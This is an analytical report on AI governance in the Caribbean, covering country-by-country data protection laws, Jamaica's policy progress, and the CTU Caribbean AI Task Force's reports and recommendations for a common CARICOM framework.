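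No Caribbean country has the computing power to train a leading AI model. This limits what the region can build more than what it can regulate, since a regulator can test a chatbot or a hiring tool on rented computers. The more serious problem is the lack of staff who know how to design such a test.

Finally, Caribbean countries are missing from many international datasets:

- ITU's 2023 index of ICT development had no scores for Belize, Guyana or Haiti.
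- Oxford Insights does not rank Montserrat.
- The latest figure for internet use in Haiti is from 2021, and there is no recent one for Dominica or Montserrat.
- ECLAC's observatory recorded no AI-related research publications between 2010 and 2022 for six Caribbean countries, including the Bahamas.
- In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had more than 1,000 AI policies in its database but none from the Caribbean, although the Dominican Republic had published a strategy the year before.

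As the OECD example shows, a government may have acted even where a dataset has a blank, but the blank makes its progress harder to demonstrate to lenders and investors. The Task Force considers being left out arguably worse than ranking last, because a country ranked last is at least part of the analysis.

### Data protection law

AI systems that sort job applicants, assess benefit claims or recognise faces process personal data, so a data protection law already covers part of what an AI law would. According to Alexander and colleagues, the laws of Barbados and Jamaica give people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing, and the right to know that such a system exists and what logic it follows. A Jamaican denied a loan by a bank's software could use these rights today, without any AI legislation.

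Eleven of CARICOM's fifteen members have enacted a statute. The Caribbean AI Task Force compiled their status from surveys made in 2024 and 2025:

| Country | Law | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bahamas | 2003 | In force, with a commissioner |
| Barbados | 2019 | In force since 2021, with a commissioner |
| Jamaica | 2020 | In force since December 2023, with a working regulator |
| Antigua and Barbuda | 2013 | Partly in force |
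| Trinidad and Tobago | 2011 | Partly in force, no functioning regulator |
| Belize | 2021 | Not fully in force |
| Guyana | 2023 | Not fully in force |
| Grenada | 2023 | Enacted, but the enforcement body is not yet working |
| St Lucia | 2011 | Enacted |
| St Kitts and Nevis | 2018 | Enacted |
| St Vincent and the Grenadines | 2003 | Never brought into force |
| Suriname | Draft of 2020 | Not enacted |
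| Dominica, Haiti | None | No statute |
| Montserrat | None of its own | Partly covered by UK arrangements |

The two entries marked only "enacted" do not show whether anyone enforces the law. The situation in St Kitts and Nevis is particularly unclear because Alexander and colleagues listed a new data protection law there as still pending in 2024.

These differences also affect cooperation. If a hospital in Barbados pooled patient records with one in Dominica to test a diagnostic system, it would be sending them to a country with no data protection statute. The Barbadian commissioner could act against the hospital in Barbados but would have no counterpart in Dominica.

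### Jamaica's path to a policy

Jamaica has prepared more than any other CARICOM member. The government set up a national task force to study AI's uses and risks and to inform a strategy. Alexander and colleagues date the task force to July 2023, while Oxford Insights and the Caribbean AI Task Force date it to 2024. Policy recommendations followed, and in 2025 the government published what the Caribbean AI Task Force calls a "policy direction".

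Jamaica also completed UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a structured review of a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. Unlike the Oxford Insights index, it gives a government detailed feedback on its own needs rather than ranking it against others. Osbourne (2026), in *AI governance loading*, reported that UNESCO officials presented the finished report to Andrew Wheatley, the minister responsible for science and technology, in early April 2026, and that Jamaica was moving on to drafting. Wheatley said Jamaica was among the first Caribbean countries to complete the assessment, according to the Office of the Prime Minister's *Jamaica Takes the Lead on AI*. Antigua and Barbuda has also completed one.

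Jamaica's draft policy was due for consultation in late 2026, so adoption before 2027 is unlikely. But Iida and colleagues wrote that Jamaica had already published an AI strategy, which had strengthened its readiness. The Caribbean AI Task Force could not confirm any adopted strategy. Oxford Insights may have counted the recommendations or the policy direction as a strategy. If so, part of Jamaica's rise in the ranking came from a document that did not commit the government to anything.

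Jamaica's weaknesses are mostly outside the policy process. It scored only 17.4 on development and diffusion in the 2025 index and ranked 13th of 19 countries in ILIA, partly because of limited engineering depth, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Jamaica ranks 13th in regional AI index, UN body reports* (2026).

### Four other governments

The Dominican Republic published its AI strategy in 2023, before any CARICOM member had one. The strategy's aims include commissioning the country's first supercomputer. In the 2025 index, the Dominican Republic scored 70.6 on public sector adoption, about twice Jamaica's 34.6, but it scored lower than Jamaica on governance and resilience. However, ECLAC found in August 2025 that no Caribbean state had passed a national law on AI.

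Trinidad and Tobago created a ministry with responsibility for AI in 2025 and began a UNESCO assessment the same year. In early 2026 it was developing a strategy. AI has political attention and a responsible minister, but the country has no working data protection regulator.

The Bahamas has the opposite combination. It has had a data protection law since 2003, and it ranked 40th in the world in ITU's 2023 index of ICT development, the best result in the Caribbean. It scored only 8 on policy capacity in the Oxford Insights index because it was still developing its AI strategy and had little other AI policy.

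Guyana has concentrated on infrastructure, including plans for a sovereign cloud, which would put data storage and computing under national control. It had not reported a UNESCO assessment. There was no sign by December 2026 that Guyana, Trinidad and Tobago or the Bahamas had adopted an AI strategy.

### Whether a national strategy has to come first

The Caribbean AI Task Force regards the lack of a strategy as the main weakness and the source of many others, such as unclear responsibilities, poor guidance on procurement and scattered spending on skills. This view has some merit. If a health ministry wants to buy a diagnostic system and nobody has decided which agency approves it, the ministry may buy it without any checks, or the purchase may stall.

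The index scores only weakly support the argument that a strategy is the precondition for everything else. Cuba has published a strategy, according to Iida and colleagues, but it scored 4.5 on public sector adoption and 35 on governance. The Bahamas has no strategy but scored 42 and 54. If the argument were right, one would expect Cuba to score higher, although the evidence is inconclusive because the index is flawed and the sample has only sixteen countries.

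ECLAC has become more cautious about recommending AI-specific laws. In 2024 Alexander and colleagues recommended that governments adopt legislation on AI, data protection and cybersecurity. A year later ECLAC thought it might be too early for AI-specific laws. It suggested training legislators and regulators, and working on data protection, cybersecurity and automated decisions in the meantime. It still expected governments to develop AI strategies.

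Speed is another reason to start with the basics. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, based on a survey of 60 economies, describes officials using AI tools informally, before any official guidance exists. The survey was not specific to the Caribbean, but there is no reason to expect Caribbean officials to behave differently. Jamaica has taken about three years to go from a task force to a draft policy. A finance ministry could add standard contract conditions on testing, data ownership and changing suppliers in much less time, although a large technology company might refuse them from a small buyer.

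Laws, like strategies, can go unimplemented. St Vincent and the Grenadines passed its Privacy Act 23 years ago and has never brought it into force. For a country in that position, appointing a regulator and paying its staff would achieve more than a new strategy or law.

The case for a strategy is strongest in the larger states, where several ministries and agencies need to agree on who does what. In Grenada or Dominica, the cabinet could name a responsible ministry in a single decision, and the government could spend its limited staff time on data law and procurement. These states could also share a data protection regulator. Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia, and St Vincent and the Grenadines already coordinate telecommunications regulation through a joint authority, ECTEL. Only three CARICOM members have a data protection regulator known to be working, and none of these five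 is among them. A joint office could employ a few specialists that no single country could afford. Each country would still have to give the office legal powers, and Dominica would first need to pass a data protection law for it to enforce.

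## The Caribbean AI Task Force and the search for a common CARICOM position

Before the CTU set up its AI Task Force in 2025, regional and international bodies had produced several texts on AI for the Caribbean. UNESCO wrote a Caribbean AI Policy Roadmap in 2021 and updated it in 2024. ECLAC describes the Roadmap's purpose as helping policymakers build governance frameworks that reduce the risks of AI. The Roadmap starts from UNESCO's global Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which all UNESCO member states adopted in 2021. However, the Roadmap is only advice, and governments are not committed to following it.

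In 2023 CARICOM adopted a Declaration on Autonomous Weapons Systems, which are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The declaration supports a binding international treaty to prohibit and regulate them. CARICOM governments probably found this easier to agree on than civilian AI, since they have no arms industries to protect and do not need to change how their ministries work.

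The Caribbean Examinations Council (CXC), which sets school examinations across the region, has a framework for AI in secondary schools. The framework has ten policy elements, according to Antiguan Trumpet's *CXC Unveils AI Policy Framework and Education Guidelines* (2025). Rodney Payne, the CXC's director of technological innovation, argued that it would not help for one state to move ahead while others struggled, because the examinations cross borders. Because the CXC runs the examinations, it can attach conditions on AI use to them without waiting for national parliaments.

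### The Task Force and its two reports

The CTU (2025) launched the Task Force on 18 July 2025 and appointed Craig Ramlal, an AI researcher at the University of the West Indies (UWI), as chair. Ministers approved it more than two months later at their General Conference in Kingston, Jamaica, during a week of meetings from 29 September to 3 October. Sources date the Task Force differently because some use the launch and others the ministers' resolution. The CTU (2025) dates the mandate to October. The agenda in CTU's *Joint Meeting of 53rd Executive Council and 31st General Conference of Ministers* (2025) already listed Ramlal as chair on 30 September. The resolution gave the Task Force one year to recommend harmonised policies and organise a Caribbean AI Forum.

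The CTU Caribbean AI Task Force's *Final Report* (2026) lists 37 people, including three from the CARICOM Secretariat and others from the CTU, ITU, universities, IBM and the Jamaican company GraceKennedy. Only six of CARICOM's fifteen members had officials from their own public bodies on the list: Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Grenada, Guyana, Jamaica, and Trinidad and Tobago. Five of the officials were from Trinidad and Tobago, and none were from Barbados, Haiti or Suriname. Two people on the list, Cordel Green and Junior McIntyre, had also spoken at eLAC's Santiago conference in 2024, so the task force and eLAC depend partly on the same few specialists.

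The CTU Caribbean AI Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025) came out in December as a basis for consultation. Its proposals included model laws, a shared pool of data called the Caribbean Data Commons, and language models trained on Caribbean material. The CTU and UWI launched the final report at the first Caribbean AI Forum, in St Augustine, Trinidad, on 23 and 24 July 2026. By then the Task Force had dropped or softened several of its earlier plans:

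| Earlier plan | Outcome by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model legislation | No model law in the final report |
| Support for pilot projects | Advice to governments on running their own pilots |
| Regional data centres and high-performance computing | Advice to study whether shared, distributed computing is feasible |
| Detailed implementation roadmap | Design, costing and sequencing left to governments and regional bodies |
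| Caribbean AI Forum | Held in July 2026 |

The caution about computing is sensible because large facilities are expensive. The lack of model laws is a greater loss, because a small ministry could have adapted a draft law much more easily than it could write one from a general recommendation.

### Four gaps and the problem of copied rules

The Task Force attributes the region's weak position to four gaps, adapting a scheme from a UN advisory body on which Ramlal had served:

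- **Representation:** Caribbean states have little influence in the forums that write AI rules. The rules reach them anyway, through trade agreements, restrictions on cross-border data and the terms of service of foreign suppliers.
- **Coordination:** CARICOM has no common AI instrument, so each government negotiates alone with technology companies. Most member states have well under a million people and little bargaining power.
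- **Implementation:** Governments make commitments without a budget, a responsible institution, a timetable or a way to monitor progress.
- **Research:** Universities and a few firms do research, but little of it becomes a product. A December 2025 assessment by Startup Genome, a research company, found 154 technology start-ups in fifteen Caribbean countries and put all fifteen in its earliest phase of development.

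The Task Force somewhat overstates the problem of representation when it calls Caribbean states "functionally absent" from the institutions writing the rules. They are outside the G7 and the OECD, but they belong to UNESCO and the UN General Assembly, both of which have adopted important texts on AI. Their difficulty in those bodies is finding the staff to prepare for negotiations.

The Task Force also warns against "copy-paste governance", its term for small states copying rules written for large economies. Such rules depend on a market too valuable for suppliers to leave, money for enforcement, and many institutions that can supervise complicated technology. Without these, a country can have a law that is consistent with international principles but does not work.

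The European Union's AI Act requires national authorities to supervise the market and independent bodies to assess some high-risk systems. If Grenada copied those provisions, it would need engineers and lawyers whom its telecommunications regulator does not have. A foreign supplier facing a separate Grenadian assessment might stop selling there.

The working data protection laws in Barbados and Jamaica both draw on the EU's, which is some evidence against a general rule that borrowed laws fail. A government can borrow a foreign law successfully if it pays for an office to apply it. It can also avoid some of the cost by accepting a foreign regulator's tests, though an AI system tested in Europe may still perform badly on Caribbean speech.

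The Task Force recommends making different countries' rules work together (interoperability) as an alternative to copying. Even with different AI laws, CARICOM members could agree on what "high-risk AI" means, use the same procurement forms and let a service approved in one state operate in another.

### The seven recommendations

One of the Task Force's seven recommendations is a common governance framework. The others cover:

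- **Data and infrastructure:** Governments should harmonise data protection and rules on moving data between countries, prefer open standards, and build any shared infrastructure to withstand storms.
- **Economic development:** They should help small businesses adopt AI before paying for advanced research. A separate fund would support research in stages and put a published share of the commercial returns back into new projects.
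- **Skills:** Training should range from basic AI literacy to a small number of research scholarships. Workers in exposed jobs should be able to retrain, which matters particularly in Jamaica, where outsourcing employs about 60,000 people.
- **Public services:** Governments should begin with low-risk uses, such as answering routine questions, and share the results across CARICOM before using AI in benefits decisions or policing.
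- **Disasters:** The Caribbean's disaster management agency, CDEMA, should study a regional AI early-warning system. A comparable project in the Pacific, which was not limited to AI, cost about US$4.8 million between 2021 and 2024.
- **International representation:** CARICOM should agree on a common position and choose who will represent it in global negotiations on AI.

The early-warning system is one of the stronger ideas because hurricanes cross borders, CDEMA already coordinates disaster responses, and a shared system would save each island from building its own. The recommendation on outsourcing jobs is harder to carry out because nobody knows how many higher-skilled jobs will be open to people who retrain.

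### How a common framework would work

The governance framework would build on UNESCO's Recommendation, so CARICOM would not have to negotiate ethical principles again. CARICOM would add minimum standards for transparency, risk classification and government procurement, and each country would decide how to apply them. The Task Force also wants AI systems to be tested for how well they work across different languages, dialects and population groups before governments use them.

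Suppose a health ministry in St Lucia wants software to transcribe calls to a clinic. It would first classify the risk. This would be higher than for a chatbot that gives opening hours, because a transcription error could delay treatment. The supplier would disclose how it had tested the software. The ministry would then try it on recordings of people speaking St Lucian English and Kwéyòl, the local French-based creole, and compare the error rates. If the software often made errors with Kwéyòl, the ministry could ask for improvements, have staff take those calls or reject the product.

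This kind of testing is worthwhile because, according to the Task Force, speech and language models perform measurably worse on Caribbean English and creoles. But the Task Force does not define the risk categories, set a maximum difference in error rates or decide who should collect the recordings. A shared collection would be a good project for a regional body. For example, Dominica's creole is very similar to St Lucia's, so the two countries could use much of the same material.

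The framework would also include a regional capacity to detect and respond to AI-generated disinformation. Two days before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, fake news videos claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. A small Caribbean newsroom might take longer to disprove a similar video than Ireland's national broadcaster would, and regional fact-checkers do not yet work together much.

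The Task Force wants CARICOM to use an existing regional body for oversight if possible, since established institutions tend to outlast changes of government. Elsewhere it mentions the CTU, the Caribbean Development Bank and IMPACS (CARICOM's crime and security agency) as places to pool expertise. None is an obvious choice for oversight, because the CTU cannot penalise its members, the bank mainly lends, and IMPACS concentrates on security.

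A planned Regional Regulatory Body could perhaps also supervise AI later, but it would first have to start regulating telecommunications and ICT. CTU ministers again committed to establish the body within CARICOM, according to CTU's *COMMUNIQUÉ* (2025), and regulators agreed to form a team to start its operations.

### Cultural data and copyright

Caribbean music, festivals and languages matter to the region's economies as well as its identity. The Task Force cites an estimate that cultural and creative industries contribute about 5.2% of Jamaica's GDP. It warns that AI could misrepresent Caribbean history, appropriate artists' work and move valuable cultural data to foreign platforms.

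At a UWI conference in July 2025, Dr Richards-Kennedy argued that Caribbean societies should not rely on technologies shaped only by foreign datasets, because AI reproduces the patterns and inequalities in those datasets. The UWI also reports a call for more investment in the region's digital infrastructure.

These concerns lead to two demands that can conflict. Caribbean people want AI systems to handle their languages and history well, which requires more Caribbean training data. Artists and communities also want control over that data and a share of the income. The Task Force suggests a regional archive of music, oral histories and festival recordings, which would help with the first demand. But without clear licences and limits on access, the archive could also make the material easier for a foreign company to copy.

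The Task Force points to Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that used thirty years of recordings to develop language technology. It suggests that Caribbean communities should likewise keep control of their cultural data and the licensing of models built from it. But most Caribbean recordings have several possible owners. A carnival recording might involve a composer, a band, a broadcaster and a community whose traditions copyright law does not clearly protect.

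None of the seven recommendations deals directly with copyright in AI training data, although the Caribbean AI Forum's programme included intellectual property and creativity (CTU, *Caribbean Charts a United Course for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). CARICOM could start with a standard licence for public archives, covering AI training, payment and attribution. The licence would give governments and broadcasters a common basis for future deals, though it would not stop companies from using material that is already online.

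### Whether CARICOM is the only bloc without an AI instrument

The Task Force states its central claim in two ways. In one chapter, it describes CARICOM as the only comparable regional bloc without a "binding, collective" instrument on AI, and in another, as the only major bloc without any collective instrument. The difference matters because most of the instruments the Task Force compares are not binding.

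Of the ten instruments in the comparison, only the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI are binding. The African Union has a strategy, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has voluntary guidance, and the Arab League and the Organization of American States have declaratory texts. The rest are the 2023 Santiago AI declaration and voluntary principles or processes from the OECD, G7 and G20. CARICOM is therefore like most regional organisations in having no binding rules on AI.

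The broader claim, that CARICOM is the only bloc without an AI instrument of any kind, is more plausible but still unproven. The comparison leaves out the Pacific Islands Forum, although the Task Force elsewhere describes it as comparable. It also omits Mercosur (the South American trade bloc) and the Economic Community of West African States. If any of these lacks an AI instrument, the claim is false. The comparison does include the OECD, G7 and G20, which are not regional blocs.

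The table's entry for CARICOM, "None", is also a problem. At the conference that approved the Task Force, CTU ministers adopted a Caribbean Digital and AI Policy Framework, with principles for ethical AI, data sovereignty, digital assets and policy harmonisation. The framework is a collective Caribbean text on AI that CTU members have a duty to follow, although it is not CARICOM-wide because Haiti is outside the CTU. It should have been listed, since the table includes ASEAN's voluntary guidance.

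The 2023 declaration on autonomous weapons is a CARICOM instrument too, though it covers only one use of AI. It would be more accurate to claim only that, by July 2026, the Task Force knew of no general AI governance instrument covering all of CARICOM. That is still a good reason to write one, whether or not other regions have done so.

### Costs left to others

The Task Force left out a costed implementation plan, budget allocations and the design of any financing scheme, arguing that these decisions belonged to the institutions that would carry out the work. It also declined to forecast how AI would develop, and it did not propose one model for every country because Caribbean states differ in size and resources.

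The last two choices are reasonable. The decision on costs is harder to defend because the Task Force identifies weak implementation as a central problem and criticises earlier commitments for lacking costs, responsible institutions and timetables. It also says its recommendations emphasise institutional responsibility and sequencing, but later leaves sequencing to others.

At the July forum, the CTU's Nigel Cassimire asked for commitments that were "time-bound, fundable and measurable", according to The UWI (2026). The task force's recommendations contain no deadlines or spending targets, so governments would have to add both. As a temporary advisory group, the task force could not set national budgets, but it could have estimated the cost of a shared testing office with five or ten staff, named a lead agency for each recommendation and suggested a first deadline. The recommendation on disasters,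 which names CDEMA, comes closest.

### CARICOM's decisions and programmes in 2026

In June 2026, a month before the final report came out, CARICOM's ICT ministers "reviewed and agreed on frameworks" for digital cooperation, AI, cybersecurity and digital skills (CARICOM, 2026). CARICOM's announcement did not describe the AI framework's contents or legal status. The Task Force still listed no CARICOM instrument in July, even though CARICOM's deputy secretary-general was a member. The June framework may therefore have been a plan for cooperation rather than a set of common rules.

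CARICOM has also adopted a Strategic Framework for Digital Resilience for 2025–2030. Grenada's prime minister, Dickon Mitchell, who leads on science and technology for CARICOM, cited it in June as a sign of progress. *Message from Dr Carla Barnett, Secretary-General, Caribbean Community (Caricom)* says the framework makes digital skills a priority. Training in these skills could help governments use AI even without common regulations.

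The heads of government have discussed AI but had not produced a general AI instrument by the time of the July forum. At their February 2026 meeting, Jamaica's prime minister, Andrew Holness, described the disruptive growth of AI as a defining feature of the new global system, according to Our Today's *Holness calls for strategic recalibration at CARICOM's 50th Heads of Government meeting* (2026). After their next meeting, in St Lucia, the Bahamian prime minister, Philip Davis, listed climate change, security, Haiti, Cuba and economic resilience among the main subjects, but did not include AI (*Statement by Prime Minister Philip Davis*). Urgent problems leave the leaders less time for AI, which is another reason to give the detailed work to ministers.

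The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and CARICOM have a regional AI programme for 2026–2030. The Task Force says its interim report helped to shape the programme but does not give a budget or a list of projects. Earlier cooperation between UNDP and CARICOM focused on public servants. In March 2025, UNDP (2025) announced that the CARICOM Secretariat had fully endorsed its training work, which included a four-part online series on AI in government. If the new programme also trains public servants, it could address the staff shortages that make common rules difficult to apply, although an online course is not enough to train someone to audit a complex AI system.

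### A Caribbean voice at the UN

The CTU made a submission on AI to the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that world leaders adopted in September 2024. Drawing on UNESCO's Roadmap, the CTU raised concerns about ethics, privacy, security and the economic and social effects of AI. It asked for international frameworks that would reduce these risks without preventing innovation.

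The UN has since created two more permanent channels. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss common approaches. The panel took office in February 2026, and the Dialogue held its first substantive session in Geneva that July.

The CTU Caribbean AI Task Force called for a unified CARICOM position in December 2025, seven months before the Geneva session. It repeated the recommendation in its final report, but the report's launch in late July came too late to help governments prepare for Geneva. CARICOM has more time before future sessions to choose representatives and agree on what they should ask for.

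A joint position would let one well-prepared team speak for fourteen sovereign states. Caribbean governments already do something similar on climate change through the Alliance of Small Island States. On AI, they could ask for affordable access to computing, help with testing systems on local languages, and control over cultural data. Governments hoping to attract foreign AI companies may resist strict conditions on data, so CARICOM would need to settle that disagreement before negotiating on data.
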